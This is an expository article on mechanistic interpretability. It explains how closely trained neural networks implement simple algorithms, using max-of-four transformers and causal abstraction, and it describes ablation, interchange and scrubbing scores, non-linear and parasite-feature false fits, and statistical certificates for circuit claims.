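# When a Neural Network Only Approximately Implements an Algorithm: Measuring and Bounding the Gap

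## What does it mean for a network to implement an algorithm approximately?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training sets the weights at random, then adjusts them example by example towards values that give the right outputs. This produces a function that performs a task, but no written account of how it does so. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to supply that account. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a complicated compiled program back into readable source code.

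Good source code recovered from a compiled program behaves like the original when compiled again, but reverse-engineering a neural network usually yields a short, clean algorithm that the weights implement only approximately. An *explanation* is a human-stated algorithm together with a map from its steps to the parts of the network that carry them out. An *idealised model* is a simplified network, built from an explanation, that follows the stated algorithm exactly. The *remainder*, or error term, is whatever the real network computes beyond the idealised model.

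Treating the network's own sequence of matrix multiplications as the algorithm would leave no remainder. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) considers this option but requires the algorithm to be shorter than the program. A program P has a "succinct" algorithm A only if size(A) ≤ f(size(P)), where the function f sets how much shorter A must be. By that standard, most arbitrary settings of the weights should have no succinct algorithm. Training does not produce arbitrary settings, so short descriptions do sometimes exist, but they probably lose some detail.

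### The parts of a small transformer

A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and whole numbers in the example below. The network assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers), adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, and passes the results through one or more layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. A final matrix then turns the vector at the last position into *logits*, one score for each possible answer, and the network outputs the answer with the highest logit. The *margin* is the right answer's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong answers, so a negative margin means a mistake.

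Attention is the operation that moves information between positions. For the last position, the network computes a score for every position in the sequence. It then applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, giving positive weights that add up to 1. The last position then receives the weighted average of the information at all the positions. To "attend" to a token means only to give it a large share of the weight.

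Elhage and colleagues showed that this operation splits into two parts that researchers can study separately. The query-key circuit determines how much weight each token gets, and the output-value circuit determines how a token affects the logits when it gets weight. (A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components that researchers credit with a given behaviour.) A network whose only layer is an attention layer has one other route from input to output, the direct path, which takes the last token's vector straight to the logits. Apart from the softmax, all of this is matrix multiplication, so researchers can multiply the matrices out into tables with one row and one column per token and inspect them.

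### The largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 networks of this kind, each from a different random starting point, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one layer, one attention head (a single copy of the attention operation) and vectors of length 32, for a total of 8,320 weights. The task is small because the aim was to prove theorems about the networks' accuracy, and four numbers was the longest list for which running every input was still feasible. There are 64⁴ possible lists, about 16.8 million. Training used 384,000 random lists, and the trained networks answered correctly on an average of 99.92% of all possible lists.

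The explanation is that the query-key circuit attends to the largest number and the output-value circuit copies it. In the idealised model, all the attention weight goes to the largest number, and attending to 40, for example, raises only the logit of 40. Position has no effect in this model, and the direct path contributes nothing to the output.

The real weights come close to this. The attention scores fill a 64-by-64 table, with a row for each possible last number in the list (the query) and a column for each number that it might attend to (the key). Any such table is a sum of simpler tables, each the product of a column of numbers, a row of numbers and a strength, called a *singular value*. Keeping only the few strongest of these simpler tables gives a *low-rank approximation*, the closest one possible with that many tables.

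In the 151 networks the first singular value averages about 7,800 and the second about 13, so a single piece accounts for nearly the whole table:

score(query, key) ≈ 7,800 × u(query) × v(key) ÷ √32

The division by √32 is a standard scaling step. The entries of u are all close to 1/8, so the score hardly depends on the query. The entries of v increase steadily with the key. On average, the score rises by 1.236 each time the key goes up by one. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, a step of that size multiplies the attention weight by e^1.236, or about 3.44. The networks therefore attend much more to larger numbers, but not only to the largest.

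The other parts are also close to the ideal but not exact. The scores contain a term that depends on a number's position in the list, with an average size of 0.31. Gross and colleagues tried an *ablation*, which means replacing part of a network's activity with a fixed or sampled value to see what changes. Setting the position terms to zero raised average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%. As for copying, a number's own logit in the output-value table is on average 21.68 higher than the other entries in its row. But for numbers below about 7, some other entry is higher, and copying is unreliable.

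The direct path contributes entries of about 2.5 in size. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, these entries are partly systematic. They bias the output towards larger numbers whatever the input, and slightly towards the last number in the list. Both biases are reasonable when predicting a maximum, but the explanation includes neither.

### A near tie, worked by hand

The following example uses the list 40, 39, 39, 39. It is calculated from the averages reported for the 151 networks, so it may not match the behavior of any actual network exactly.

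If the attention weight on one 39 is one unit, the 40 has 3.44 units, and its share is 3.44 ÷ (3.44 + 3), or 53%. The three 39s hold the other 47%. If the network copies both numbers with average strength, the 40's logit exceeds the 39's by 0.534 × 21.68 − 0.466 × 21.68, or about 1.5. On an easy list such as 40, 30, 12, 7, the same calculation gives nearly the full 21.7.

So the right answer wins, but by an amount that the neglected parts of the network could easily overturn:

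- The entries of the direct path, at about 2.5, are larger than the margin.
- A shift of only 0.14 in the score of the 40 relative to the 39s would level the attention, and the position terms average 0.31.
- If the network copied 40 about 13% more weakly than it copied 39, the answer would be 39.

The slope is also an average. The 40 outweighs three 39s only if the score rises by more than ln 3, about 1.10, from 39 to 40. In the closely examined network, the rise per step has a mean of 1.22 and a standard deviation of 0.13, so a rise one standard deviation below the mean is too small. Whether a particular network gets this list right therefore depends on its individual entries rather than the averages.

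Now add a fourth 39 and keep the slope. The 40's share drops to 3.44 ÷ 7.44, or 46%, and it loses. A network built for four numbers never receives such a list, so this costs it nothing in accuracy. It does bear on what the network has learned. "Attend to the largest and copy it" is correct for lists of any length, and these weights, stretched to a fifth position, would not be. (Gross and colleagues also trained networks for longer lists, but those are separate networks with weights of their own.)

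High accuracy on the trained range cannot establish that a network implements an algorithm, and this holds well beyond this toy example. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and a co-author (2026) trained three ten-layer transformers to read off a chosen digit of a number written in a chosen base. The networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base held out of training, but the paper notes that this does not prove unbounded algorithmic generalisation.

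### Is it still the same algorithm?

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a strict definition of implementation. It treats both the algorithm and the network as causal models, which are systems of variables where some variables fix the values of others. The network implements the algorithm if there is a suitable translation from its internal states to the algorithm's variables under which interventions agree. This means that if we change something inside the network, let it run and translate the result, we must get what the algorithm gives after the corresponding change. The paper's example is a small hand-built network that meets this definition for a simple algorithm, which takes two pairs of objects and checks whether the objects match in both pairs or differ in both pairs.

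They then imagine a network that matches the procedure "nearly, but not perfectly". For one pair of inputs that differ, its internal state is the one it normally has when the inputs are the same, and the output is wrong. Strictly speaking, this network implements a different algorithm, which is the original plus an exception. By the same reasoning, a max-of-four network that makes mistakes implements "attend to the largest and copy it" plus a list of exceptions, rather than the rule itself.

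Geiger and colleagues give two reasons to prefer the rule without the catalogue of failures. They suggest that routinely ascribing simpler algorithms may predict behaviour better, and they point out that an internal state can only be called a *mis*representation if there is an ideal for it to depart from. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) similarly argues that knowing which symbolic system a network approximates gives real insight into why it behaves as it does. This seems right for the four-number task, where the rule explains why 40 beats 12 and a catalogue of failures would not. But anyone who has to rely on the network will also want the catalogue, and the rule doesn't help compile it.

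Another reason to keep the two apart is that training selects for behaviour. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) points out that many settings of the weights can produce the same behaviour, so a study of one network may end up describing accidents of its training run. The 151 networks are a small example. The same rule fits all of them, but the number below which copying becomes unreliable varies from one to the next (6.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2), and so does the size of the position terms.

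Matching outputs is too weak a test of whether a network implements an algorithm. A lookup table with 16.8 million entries would always give the largest number without attending to or copying anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore separate behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match as well. From here on, *faithfulness* means explanatory faithfulness, or how closely an explanation matches what the network does internally.

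### Three kinds of gap

The word "approximately" covers several different failings, and the four-number networks have all of them.

**The network may carry out a step only roughly.** In the explanation, all the attention goes to the largest number, but on the list 40, 39, 39, 39 only about half of it does. The explanation still has the right mechanism in the right place. A researcher can shrink this gap by stating the step more exactly, for instance as "attention grows 3.44-fold with each increase of 1". This makes the explanation longer and less tidy, since the amended rule no longer yields the maximum on every list.

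The explanation "attend and copy" omits the position terms and the direct path. Ablation is the natural way to check whether such omissions matter. Ablating the position terms barely changes the average result, so they rarely matter on the lists included in that average, but they are still large enough to matter on a near tie.

**Inputs on which the network does something else.** On the list 3, 1, 0, 2, the attention may well favour the 3, but the network copies small numbers unreliably, so the highest logit can belong to another number. Describing the copying step more exactly would not help much, because the step itself fails here. A better fix is to narrow the claim to lists whose largest number is at least about 7. Unreliable copying of small numbers does most of its harm when all four numbers are small, and a cutoff of 7 excludes only 7⁴ = 2,401 lists, about 0.014% of the total.

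The boundary between the kinds depends partly on the explanation. If someone adds "and lean slightly towards large answers" to the algorithm, part of the direct path from omitted activity becomes a step that the network carries out roughly. The remainder always depends on the particular explanation as well as the network.

### Average case and worst case

All three kinds of gap can be measured in two ways. *Average-case error* is how much the gap matters on average over some distribution of inputs. *Worst-case error* is the most it can matter on any single input.

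The position terms show how much average-case and worst-case effects can differ. On average, they either don't affect accuracy or reduce it very slightly. In the worst case, which includes lists like 40, 39, 39, 39, they may be enough to change the answer. Only 252 lists, about one in 67,000, consist of a number and three copies of the number just below it, in any order. A random training set of 384,000 lists would contain around six of them. A network that got all 252 wrong would lose less than 0.002 percentage points of accuracy.

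An average accuracy also applies only to the input distribution it was measured on. The 99.92% is for numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 63. If the lists contained only numbers from 0 to 6, the unreliable copying would affect every input, and the 99.92% would not be a useful estimate of accuracy on those lists. The figure is also an average over 151 networks. The average shortfall from perfect accuracy is 0.08 percentage points and the standard deviation across networks is 0.15, so some networks must be considerably worse than the average and most of them better.

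Worst-case error doesn't depend on how often an input occurs, which makes it attractive to anyone who wants a guarantee, but it is much harder to establish. With four numbers, we can run the network on all 16.8 million lists. With twenty, there are about 10³⁶ lists, so a claim about the worst of them has to come from reasoning about the weights. If that reasoning doesn't account for how the pieces of the remainder combine, we have to assume they combine in the most damaging way possible, even if they never do.

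## How is the gap between algorithm and network defined and measured?

The strict test of implementation that Geiger, Harding and Icard use, in which interventions on the network and on the algorithm must have matching effects, goes by the name *causal abstraction*. Beckers and Halpern set out an exact version in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018). Call the translation from network states to algorithm states τ. It also settles which interventions correspond. Fixing part of the network at some value matches fixing one of the algorithm's variables if the network states that remain possible translate into exactly the algorithm states that remain possible. Write ω for this matching. The algorithm is then an abstraction of the network if, for every input x and every permitted intervention I,

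τ(network run on x with I) = algorithm run on x with ω(I)

Comparing outputs on ordinary inputs covers only the case where I changes nothing.

Whether an abstraction passes the test depends on which values are permitted. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* constructs one that passes over a variable's stated range but makes a wrong prediction when the range is widened. The same problem arises when the max-of-four networks are given a fifth number.

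### A distance in place of an equation

Trained networks almost never satisfy the equation. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, regard this as the normal condition of science (the ideal gas law is also slightly wrong about every real gas) and measure how far apart the two sides are:

d = max over I and x of distance( τ(network run on x with I), algorithm run on x with ω(I) )

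The distance is zero exactly when the strict definition holds. If the inputs have a probability distribution, a second version of the distance averages over x but still takes the maximum over I.

An invented network with two internal variables shows what these formulas measure. Its task is to give the larger of two numbers a and b, each from 0 to 3. One part computes h, the larger number, without error. A direct path adds some of the last number, b, so that

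y = 0.8h + 0.2b

and the network answers with y rounded to the nearest whole number. The explanation has a variable M, the larger of a and b, and an output Y equal to M. The map sends h to M and y to Y. The network is right on 15 of the 16 possible lists. On the list 3, 0 it gets y = 2.4 and answers 2.

Suppose we fix h at a value m. The network gives 0.8m + 0.2b and the algorithm gives m, so the gap is 0.2 × |m − b|. Its maximum is 0.6, at m = 3 and b = 0 (or the reverse). The expected version averages the gap over b for each m. At m = 3 the gaps are 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, with a mean of 0.3. The mean is also 0.3 at m = 0 and is 0.2 at the middle values, so the expected distance is the largest mean, 0.3. (The full definition also searches for the best way to match the two models' inputs, which makes no difference here.) Without intervention, the average gap is only 0.125, because b and h tend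 to agree on ordinary inputs, which hides how much the output depends on b.

Beckers and colleagues let the user, who may care about some variables and not others, choose the distance. They also offer a version that counts how often the gap exceeds a threshold. In the example, rounding goes wrong when the gap passes 0.5, and under the worst intervention this happens for a quarter of inputs.

Many low-level states can correspond to one high-level state, and some of them are bizarre. For example, setting a room to 70°F does not normally mean superheating one corner and freezing the rest. Beckers and colleagues therefore allow a probability distribution over the ways of carrying out an intervention. This matters for networks because a great many internal states would translate to "M = 3", and no input ever produces most of them.

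### Three working scores

Nobody can try every intervention on a network of realistic size. Researchers use cheaper scores, each of which is an average over some sample.

**Ablation scores** test a circuit. The researcher ablates everything outside it and compares average performance over many inputs with the original network's. In the example the circuit is h, and the direct path lies outside it. The result depends heavily on what replaces b on that path:

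| Value put in place of b | Lists answered correctly, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| b itself (no ablation) | 15 |
| Its average, 1.5 | 16 |
| The last number of a random list | 14 on average |
| Zero | 9 |
| The worst value for each list | 8 |

So the same circuit in the same network scores anywhere from 50% to 100%. The last row is a pessimal ablation, the only one of these that gives a guaranteed lower bound. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders reported in 2024 that scores for circuits in language models are highly sensitive to such choices. An ablation score also doesn't measure what the parts inside the circuit do, so it can reach 100% before anyone has stated an algorithm.

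**Interchange intervention accuracy** tests whether the network follows the algorithm's stated steps. An *interchange intervention* copies internal activity from the network's run on one input (the source) into its run on another (the base). The researcher makes the corresponding substitution in the algorithm and checks whether the network's and algorithm's final answers agree. The score is the share of base–source pairs for which the answers agree.

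For the base list (1, 0) and the source list (3, 2), copying h = 3 into the base run gives 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4, so the network outputs 2, while the algorithm with M = 3 outputs 3. The network and the algorithm agree on 224 of all 256 pairs, or 87.5%. This average covers only internal states that some real input produces. It also compares only final outputs, so it misses internal errors that cancel each other.

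**Causal scrubbing**, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests an explanation by randomising everything that should be irrelevant if the explanation is correct. For each input, the researcher replaces the activity of each part of the network with that part's activity on another input where, according to the explanation, it should be doing the same thing. Parts the explanation leaves out can take their activity from any input. If average performance is preserved, the explanation includes the distinctions that matter.

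Here h can only come from a list with the same maximum, which changes nothing, while b on the direct path can come from any list. Scrubbing lowers the number of lists the network gets right from 15 to an average of 14, but it changes the results on eight lists. The list 3, 0, which the network always got wrong, is now right three times in four, and seven lists that it always got right are now wrong one time in four. Averaging over inputs lets the gain on 3, 0 offset some of the losses on the other seven.

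### Checking the steps as well as the answer

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, object that interchange accuracy and causal scrubbing never directly compare intermediate steps. They borrow a remedy from abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing programs by tracking simplified values, such as the sign of a number instead of the number itself. Their scheme needs two translations for each layer. An abstraction function turns the network's activity into the explanation's symbols, and a concretisation function turns symbols back into activity. Four axioms then each have to hold on a fraction of at least 1 − ε of inputs:

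- *Prefix equivalence*: run the network up to some layer and translate. The result matches the explanation run up to the same step.
- *Component equivalence*: the same comparison for a single step, starting from the network's own translated state.
- *Prefix replaceability*: run the explanation up to some step, turn its symbols into activity, and let the network finish. The output stays the same.
- *Component replaceability*: the same test with only one step swapped in.

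The prefix axioms don't follow from the component axioms in any useful form, because small errors at each step can compound. All four axioms are easy to estimate by counting violations on a test set.

Palumbo and colleagues' main test case is a two-layer transformer that decides whether a 2-SAT formula is satisfiable. A 2-SAT formula is a list of two-term clauses, such as "x₀ or not x₁", and it is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. They trained the network on formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, and it reached 99.76% accuracy on test data. In their explanation, the first layer parses the formula into clauses, 34 neurons in the second layer check the formula against the 32 possible assignments, and the network outputs "satisfiable" if any of those neurons is active.

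They tried two accounts of what makes each neuron active. The simple account gives each neuron a list of assignments and predicts that it is active if the formula is true under any of them. The more complicated account uses decision trees, which can also represent assignments that make a neuron less active. The figures are upper ends of 95% confidence intervals for ε:

| Account of the 34 neurons | Internal state mispredicted | Output changed when the account replaces the layers | The same, without amplification |
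|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% | 24.9% |
| Simple lists | 30.9% | 0.29% | 13.5% |

In the two middle columns, the simple lists are much worse at predicting which neurons are active but better at reproducing the answer. This is probably because one active neuron is enough to give the answer "satisfiable", so a mistake about one neuron often doesn't change the answer. Anyone who looked only at outputs would choose the less faithful account.

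The last column concerns the concretisation function. When the explanation calls a neuron active, Palumbo and colleagues set its activity to 2, well above the 0.5 they count as active. Without this amplification, the share of changed outputs rises about twentyfold for the trees and more than fortyfold for the lists. As with ablation, the result of a substitution test depends on both the explanation and the values the researcher substitutes.

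The equivalence axioms also require someone to decide when two states count as equal. For the parsing layer, ε is 0.004% if "x₀ or x₁" equals "x₁ or x₀", and 84.9% if order matters. Ignoring the order seems right here, because the second layer hardly responds to it. The choice is harder for their second network, which adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113, because its intermediate values are continuous. If states count as equal whenever they have the same downstream effects, the match on the test set is perfect. If they count as equal when they agree to one decimal place, ε for the middle step is 1, so no guarantee remains. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that the looser standard removes variation that doesn't matter for the output, but also weakens the check on internal steps that the axioms were meant to supply.

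### Maps that fit anything

So far the map has matched each algorithm variable to one named part of the network. In trained networks a variable is usually spread over many neurons, so researchers search for it by training an *alignment map*, a reversible function that re-expresses a layer's activity in new coordinates, to make interchange accuracy as high as possible. This search can raise the score without improving the explanation, as the two-number network shows. Suppose a researcher claims that M is stored in the combination 0.8h + 0.2b, not in h. Copying this combination from source to base gives the algorithm's answer on 240 of the 256 pairs, up from 224. But the combination is simply y, the output before rounding, so the new explanation amounts only to the claim that the network has an answer just before giving it.

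*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, with no restriction on the map and under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, at least for interventions built from real inputs. The assumptions are that the possible inputs are countable, different inputs always produce different activity in every layer, every output is reachable from every layer, the network has enough room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order, and the network solves the task. The proof relies mainly on the second and third, which let the map in effect run the algorithm itself. If a layer's activity identifies the input, a complicated enough map can look up whatever value the algorithm's variable would take on that input. If every output is reachable, the map can turn an altered value back into activity that produces the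 required answer.

The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training finds one. One task was to complete sentences like "Ana and Ben went out. Ben gave a coin to", where the answer is Ana. The algorithm has a single inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. They used openly available Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. With a non-linear map, the algorithm fitted even the two smallest models, which never learn the task. It also fitted randomly initialised models of every size with 100% interchange accuracy. These random models had not learned to track who gives what to whom, so the score must come from the map.

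However, accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data. Testing on new material therefore exposes at least some of these false fits, but it can miss others, because the maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names.

A more powerful map may find variables that a simple map misses because the network stores them in a complicated way, but it may also find variables that aren't there. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't determine how powerful the map should be.

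### Does restricting the map restore the content?

Geiger and colleagues say that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a stated class of allowed translations between the two. They argue that a modest class has been enough in practice. For example, in a network trained to compare two pairs of objects, earlier work found no grouping of individual neurons that matched the algorithm, but rotating the coordinates revealed a match. They concede that the right class is open to dispute. Small recurrent networks can store sequences in a clearly non-linear form that a linear map would miss, though in 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model.

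Some of Sutter and colleagues' own results favour this reply. The 410-million-weight Pythia model starts to get the giving sentences right around training step 3,000. A linear map's score followed the model's accuracy, approaching 100% only at the end, while the most powerful non-linear map they used on this model scored nearly 100% even before training began. The linear score therefore carried information about the model, while the non-linear score carried almost none. But the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that it was also doing part of the task.

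Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Parasite Features* how a linear map can make a model's output appear to depend on a feature that doesn't affect it. Suppose an English language model has an extra neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the output. A linear map can still choose a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. An interchange along that direction can change the verb based on a difference in gender recorded by the inert neuron, which makes it look as though the model chooses "is" or "are" by gender. They call this a *parasite feature*.

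The algebra explains why linear maps allow it. Copying one coordinate from source to base gives

new state = base + [r · (source − base)] w

where r is the direction that the map reads and w is the direction in which it writes. Under a rotation, r and w are the same. A general invertible linear map requires only that r · w = 1. If s is a direction that steers the output, at right angles to r, then w = r + λs satisfies this for any λ. The map can read gender, write verb number, and choose λ to make the push big enough. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that this works whenever the two groups of inputs are well separated along r and tightly clustered compared with the push that the output needs. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

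They then looked for parasites in real models, using a rotation followed by an unrestricted linear map on two coordinates, which is barely more flexible than a rotation alone. In a Pythia model with a billion weights, they found a map of this kind that made a subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural, on held-out sentences. No competent model of English follows this rule, but rotations alone also had an effect, which was weaker but not negligible.

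The second case is more worrying, because a researcher might well propose this algorithm. In two-digit addition, the tens digit goes up by one when the units add up to more than nine. Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available language model, adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, but a search using rotations had not found a "carry the one" variable in it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found one using the slightly freer maps, and interventions on it changed the answer by 10, as the algorithm requires. They then trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by each number from 1 to 9. Every version worked at least 96.6% of the time. No sensible method of addition has a carry that adds 7, so success with 10 is very weak evidence that the model uses the ordinary carry.

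An ablation also suggests that the model makes little use of the two dimensions the map found. Removing them lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average (±0.13). This doesn't prove that the model never uses those two dimensions, because the drop is slightly larger than chance would suggest and networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The parasite also doesn't rule out a real carry variable stored in a non-linear form.

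The defenders' reply is therefore partly right. Restricting the class of maps makes false fits rarer, and the rotations' failure on the carry task may have been the correct result. But no class that researchers use is known to rule out false fits, and narrower classes will miss more real variables. A high interchange score needs to be compared with the score that the same kind of map gets on an algorithm the network clearly doesn't follow, or on a network with random weights. This comparison removes most of the evidence for the carry variable and nearly all of the evidence from the non-linear maps on the giving sentences.

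## How many experiments does a claim about mechanism need?

A researcher who claims that a circuit in a language model passes 95% of interchange interventions has tried only a sample of them, so the true rate may be lower. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many trials it takes to settle such a claim.

### One circuit and one threshold

Suppose we claim that a particular circuit succeeds in more than 90% of interchange interventions, and its true success rate is 95%. In each trial, we draw a random pair of prompts, make the intervention and record whether it succeeds. The highest success rate at which the claim would be false is 90%.

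The researcher tracks the odds of "95%" against "90%", starting at 1. A success multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056. A failure multiplies them by 0.05/0.10, or 0.5. When the odds reach 20, the researcher asserts the claim.

If the true rate were 90%, the average multiplier would be 0.9 × 1.056 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, so the odds would not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, they would then have at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The error level α is therefore 0.05, however often the researcher checks the running total.

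If the true rate is 95%, the logarithm of the odds grows on average by

0.95 × ln(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.10) = 0.0167

per trial. It has to reach ln 20, or 2.996, which takes about 2.996 ÷ 0.0167 ≈ 179 trials. If the true rate is 91%, the growth is only

0.91 × ln(0.91/0.90) + 0.09 × ln(0.09/0.10) = 0.000573

and the same division gives about 5,230 trials. The gap to the threshold is five times smaller and the cost is 29 times higher. Near a threshold τ, the growth per trial is roughly Δ²/(2τ(1 − τ)), where Δ is the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the cost.

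These figures are lower bounds because the multipliers above use the true rate, which a real researcher doesn't know. Practical methods spread their bets over many possible rates, so they need more trials.

### The information distance

He and colleagues generalise this calculation to any claim about a network's mechanism. They call a stopping rule a *certificate* of level α if it asserts the claim wrongly with probability at most α, whatever the mechanism is. The *information distance* D* runs from the actual mechanism θ to the nearest mechanism θ′ that would make the claim false:

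D* = max over w of min over θ′ of Σ wₐ × KL(a; θ, θ′)

Here wₐ is the share of trials given to experiment a, and KL(a; θ, θ′) is the average amount that one trial of experiment a adds to the log odds of θ against θ′. The minimum is reached at the false alternative that is hardest to rule out, and the maximum at the mix of experiments that rules it out fastest. The example has one experiment, the hardest alternative is a rate of 90%, and D* is 0.0167.

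Any certificate that is sure to assert a true claim eventually needs, on average, at least

log(1/α) / D*

trials. He and colleagues also prove that, as α approaches zero, a design that learns the best mix of experiments as it goes comes arbitrarily close to this bound.

If D* is zero, some mechanism that falsifies the claim produces the same data, or such mechanisms come arbitrarily close to doing so. A valid certificate then asserts the claim with probability at most α, regardless of the number of trials. At α = 0.05, asserting the claim at random 5% of the time, without using the data, would work as well. For example, D* is zero when the claim is that a max-of-four network attends and copies, and the only data are its answers, because a lookup table could give the same ones.

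He and colleagues construct two small noisy networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs have exactly the same probabilities for every input at the delay they study. No number of input–output trials at that delay can distinguish them, but recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

### Why the size of a circuit can jump

Researchers often want to say how many components a behaviour depends on. He et al. define circuit size as the number of components in the smallest set whose success rate exceeds a threshold. Suppose a network's best pair of attention heads succeeds 90.1% of the time and its best set of three succeeds 97% of the time. At a threshold of 90%, the circuit size is two. If a slight change in the weights lowers the pair's rate to 89.9%, the circuit size becomes three, even though the network works almost exactly as before.

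Claims near such a jump take many trials to certify. In this invented network, certifying "at most three heads suffice" takes at least 82 trials, while certifying "at most two heads suffice" takes at least 538,000. The difference comes entirely from how close each set's success rate is to the threshold.

Ordinary training moves networks back and forth across these jumps. He and colleagues followed one model over the second half of its training and measured the success rate of the best pair among 14 heads at five checkpoints. The rates were 95.8%, 93.7%, 94.4%, 94.0% and 96.3%. With a threshold of 95%, the circuit size was two at the first and last checkpoints and three at the others. Accuracy on the task stayed between 98.5% and 99.2% throughout.

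A researcher can avoid the jump by reporting the best success rate for each number of heads, because that rate changes smoothly. The shorter statement "This behaviour uses three heads" doesn't show how much the number of heads depends on choosing 90% over 91%.

### Tests on language models

He and colleagues checked the theory against known answers in GPT-2 small, a 124-million-weight language model with 144 attention heads, and in five models of the same design trained from different random seeds. The task was again to complete sentences about giving, and each base prompt had a matching source prompt in which the other person was the giver. They interchanged a chosen set of heads at the last token only, and counted the interchange as a success if the model then preferred the source prompt's answer.

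For each model, they took the 14 most influential heads and tried all 16,384 subsets on 2,048 prompt pairs, about 33.6 million interventions per model. This gave them the exact success rate of every subset on those pairs. They also tried every single head and every pair among all 144 heads, so that they wouldn't miss a smaller circuit.

All six models are at least 98.9% accurate, but at a threshold of 90%, GPT-2 small needs three heads and the others need two. Certifying three as an upper limit for GPT-2 small, whose best set of three has a success rate of 90.5%, took a median of 93,916 interventions. Certifying two for one of the other models, which has a pair with a success rate of 97.5%, took a median of 391.

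He and colleagues compared their certificates with the common practice of estimating success rates on a batch of prompts and basing the claim directly on the estimate. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this practice still produced it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. The certificates produced no false claims in 3,600 audits.

The 38% is less surprising than it may seem, because a single circuit with a true rate of 89.5% will score above 90% on 100 random prompts about 39% of the time by chance. An ordinary error bar would show that the estimate can't settle whether the true rate is above 90%. The result is a stronger argument against reporting estimates without error bars, which is common, than against using small samples.

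Choosing a circuit and scoring it on the same prompts adds a second problem, because the search favours sets of heads that happened to do well on those prompts. In ten training runs of Pythia-160m, He and colleagues audited 855 false claims that one head fewer would suffice. The search's estimates, from the 256 prompt pairs used to rank the sets, supported 151 of these false claims.

He and colleagues then tested seven models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights, for which nobody knows the exact answers. A search proposed small sets of heads, and a pilot run estimated their success rates. Before starting the audit, they wrote down each claim and how many trials they predicted it would need. Every trial in the audit used a freshly drawn prompt pair. They certified 220 of 223 claims, with between 32 and 45,329 trials each. The number of trials fell within the predicted 80% range for 89% of the certified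 claims. The three claims they couldn't certify all had a threshold of 98% and true success rates that seemed to be about 98.04% to 98.10%, so close to the threshold that the theory predicts they would need a very large number of trials.

The 220 out of 223 figure doesn't measure how often published claims about circuits are true, because He and colleagues registered a claim only if its best pilot estimate was at least 0.2 percentage points above the threshold. They also skipped one claim that was predicted to need more trials than their limit allowed. The better evidence for the theory is that the number of trials needed was predictable. The search and pilot took about 8 million interventions, far more than the 335,000 live trials for the certificates, though each intervention took less computation because it used stored activity.

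Each of these claims is that some set of at most k heads is enough, so finding one such set proves it. Proving that no smaller set is enough requires ruling out every smaller set. Ruling out all single heads in a model took roughly 1,000 interventions, and ruling out all pairs took 110,000 to 330,000. He and colleagues determined the exact circuit size in only six of their 16 combinations of model and task.

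### Other tests and error bars for circuits

Earlier statistical work started from circuits that researchers had already published. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) devised three strict tests. The circuit should do better than the full model about as often as it does worse. The network's performance without the circuit should be statistically independent of the full model's, and every connection in the circuit should matter more than a connection added at random.

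Two circuits built into networks by hand passed all three tests. Of four circuits found in trained transformers, one passed two tests, one passed one, and the two from GPT-2 small passed none. About 20% of the connections in one of those two, the published circuit for the giving task, could be removed with little effect. So could about half of those in the other, which picks a later year than the one in the prompt. Both were still more faithful than random circuits containing most of the model, so they reflect something real in the model, though imperfectly.

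Passing these tests is weaker evidence than it may seem, because each test assumes that the circuit has the desired property and looks for evidence against it. With a small sample, a circuit that lacks the property is more likely to pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the first two tests miss a real difference. A certificate instead requires evidence for the claim, so a sample that is too small leaves the claim unproved.

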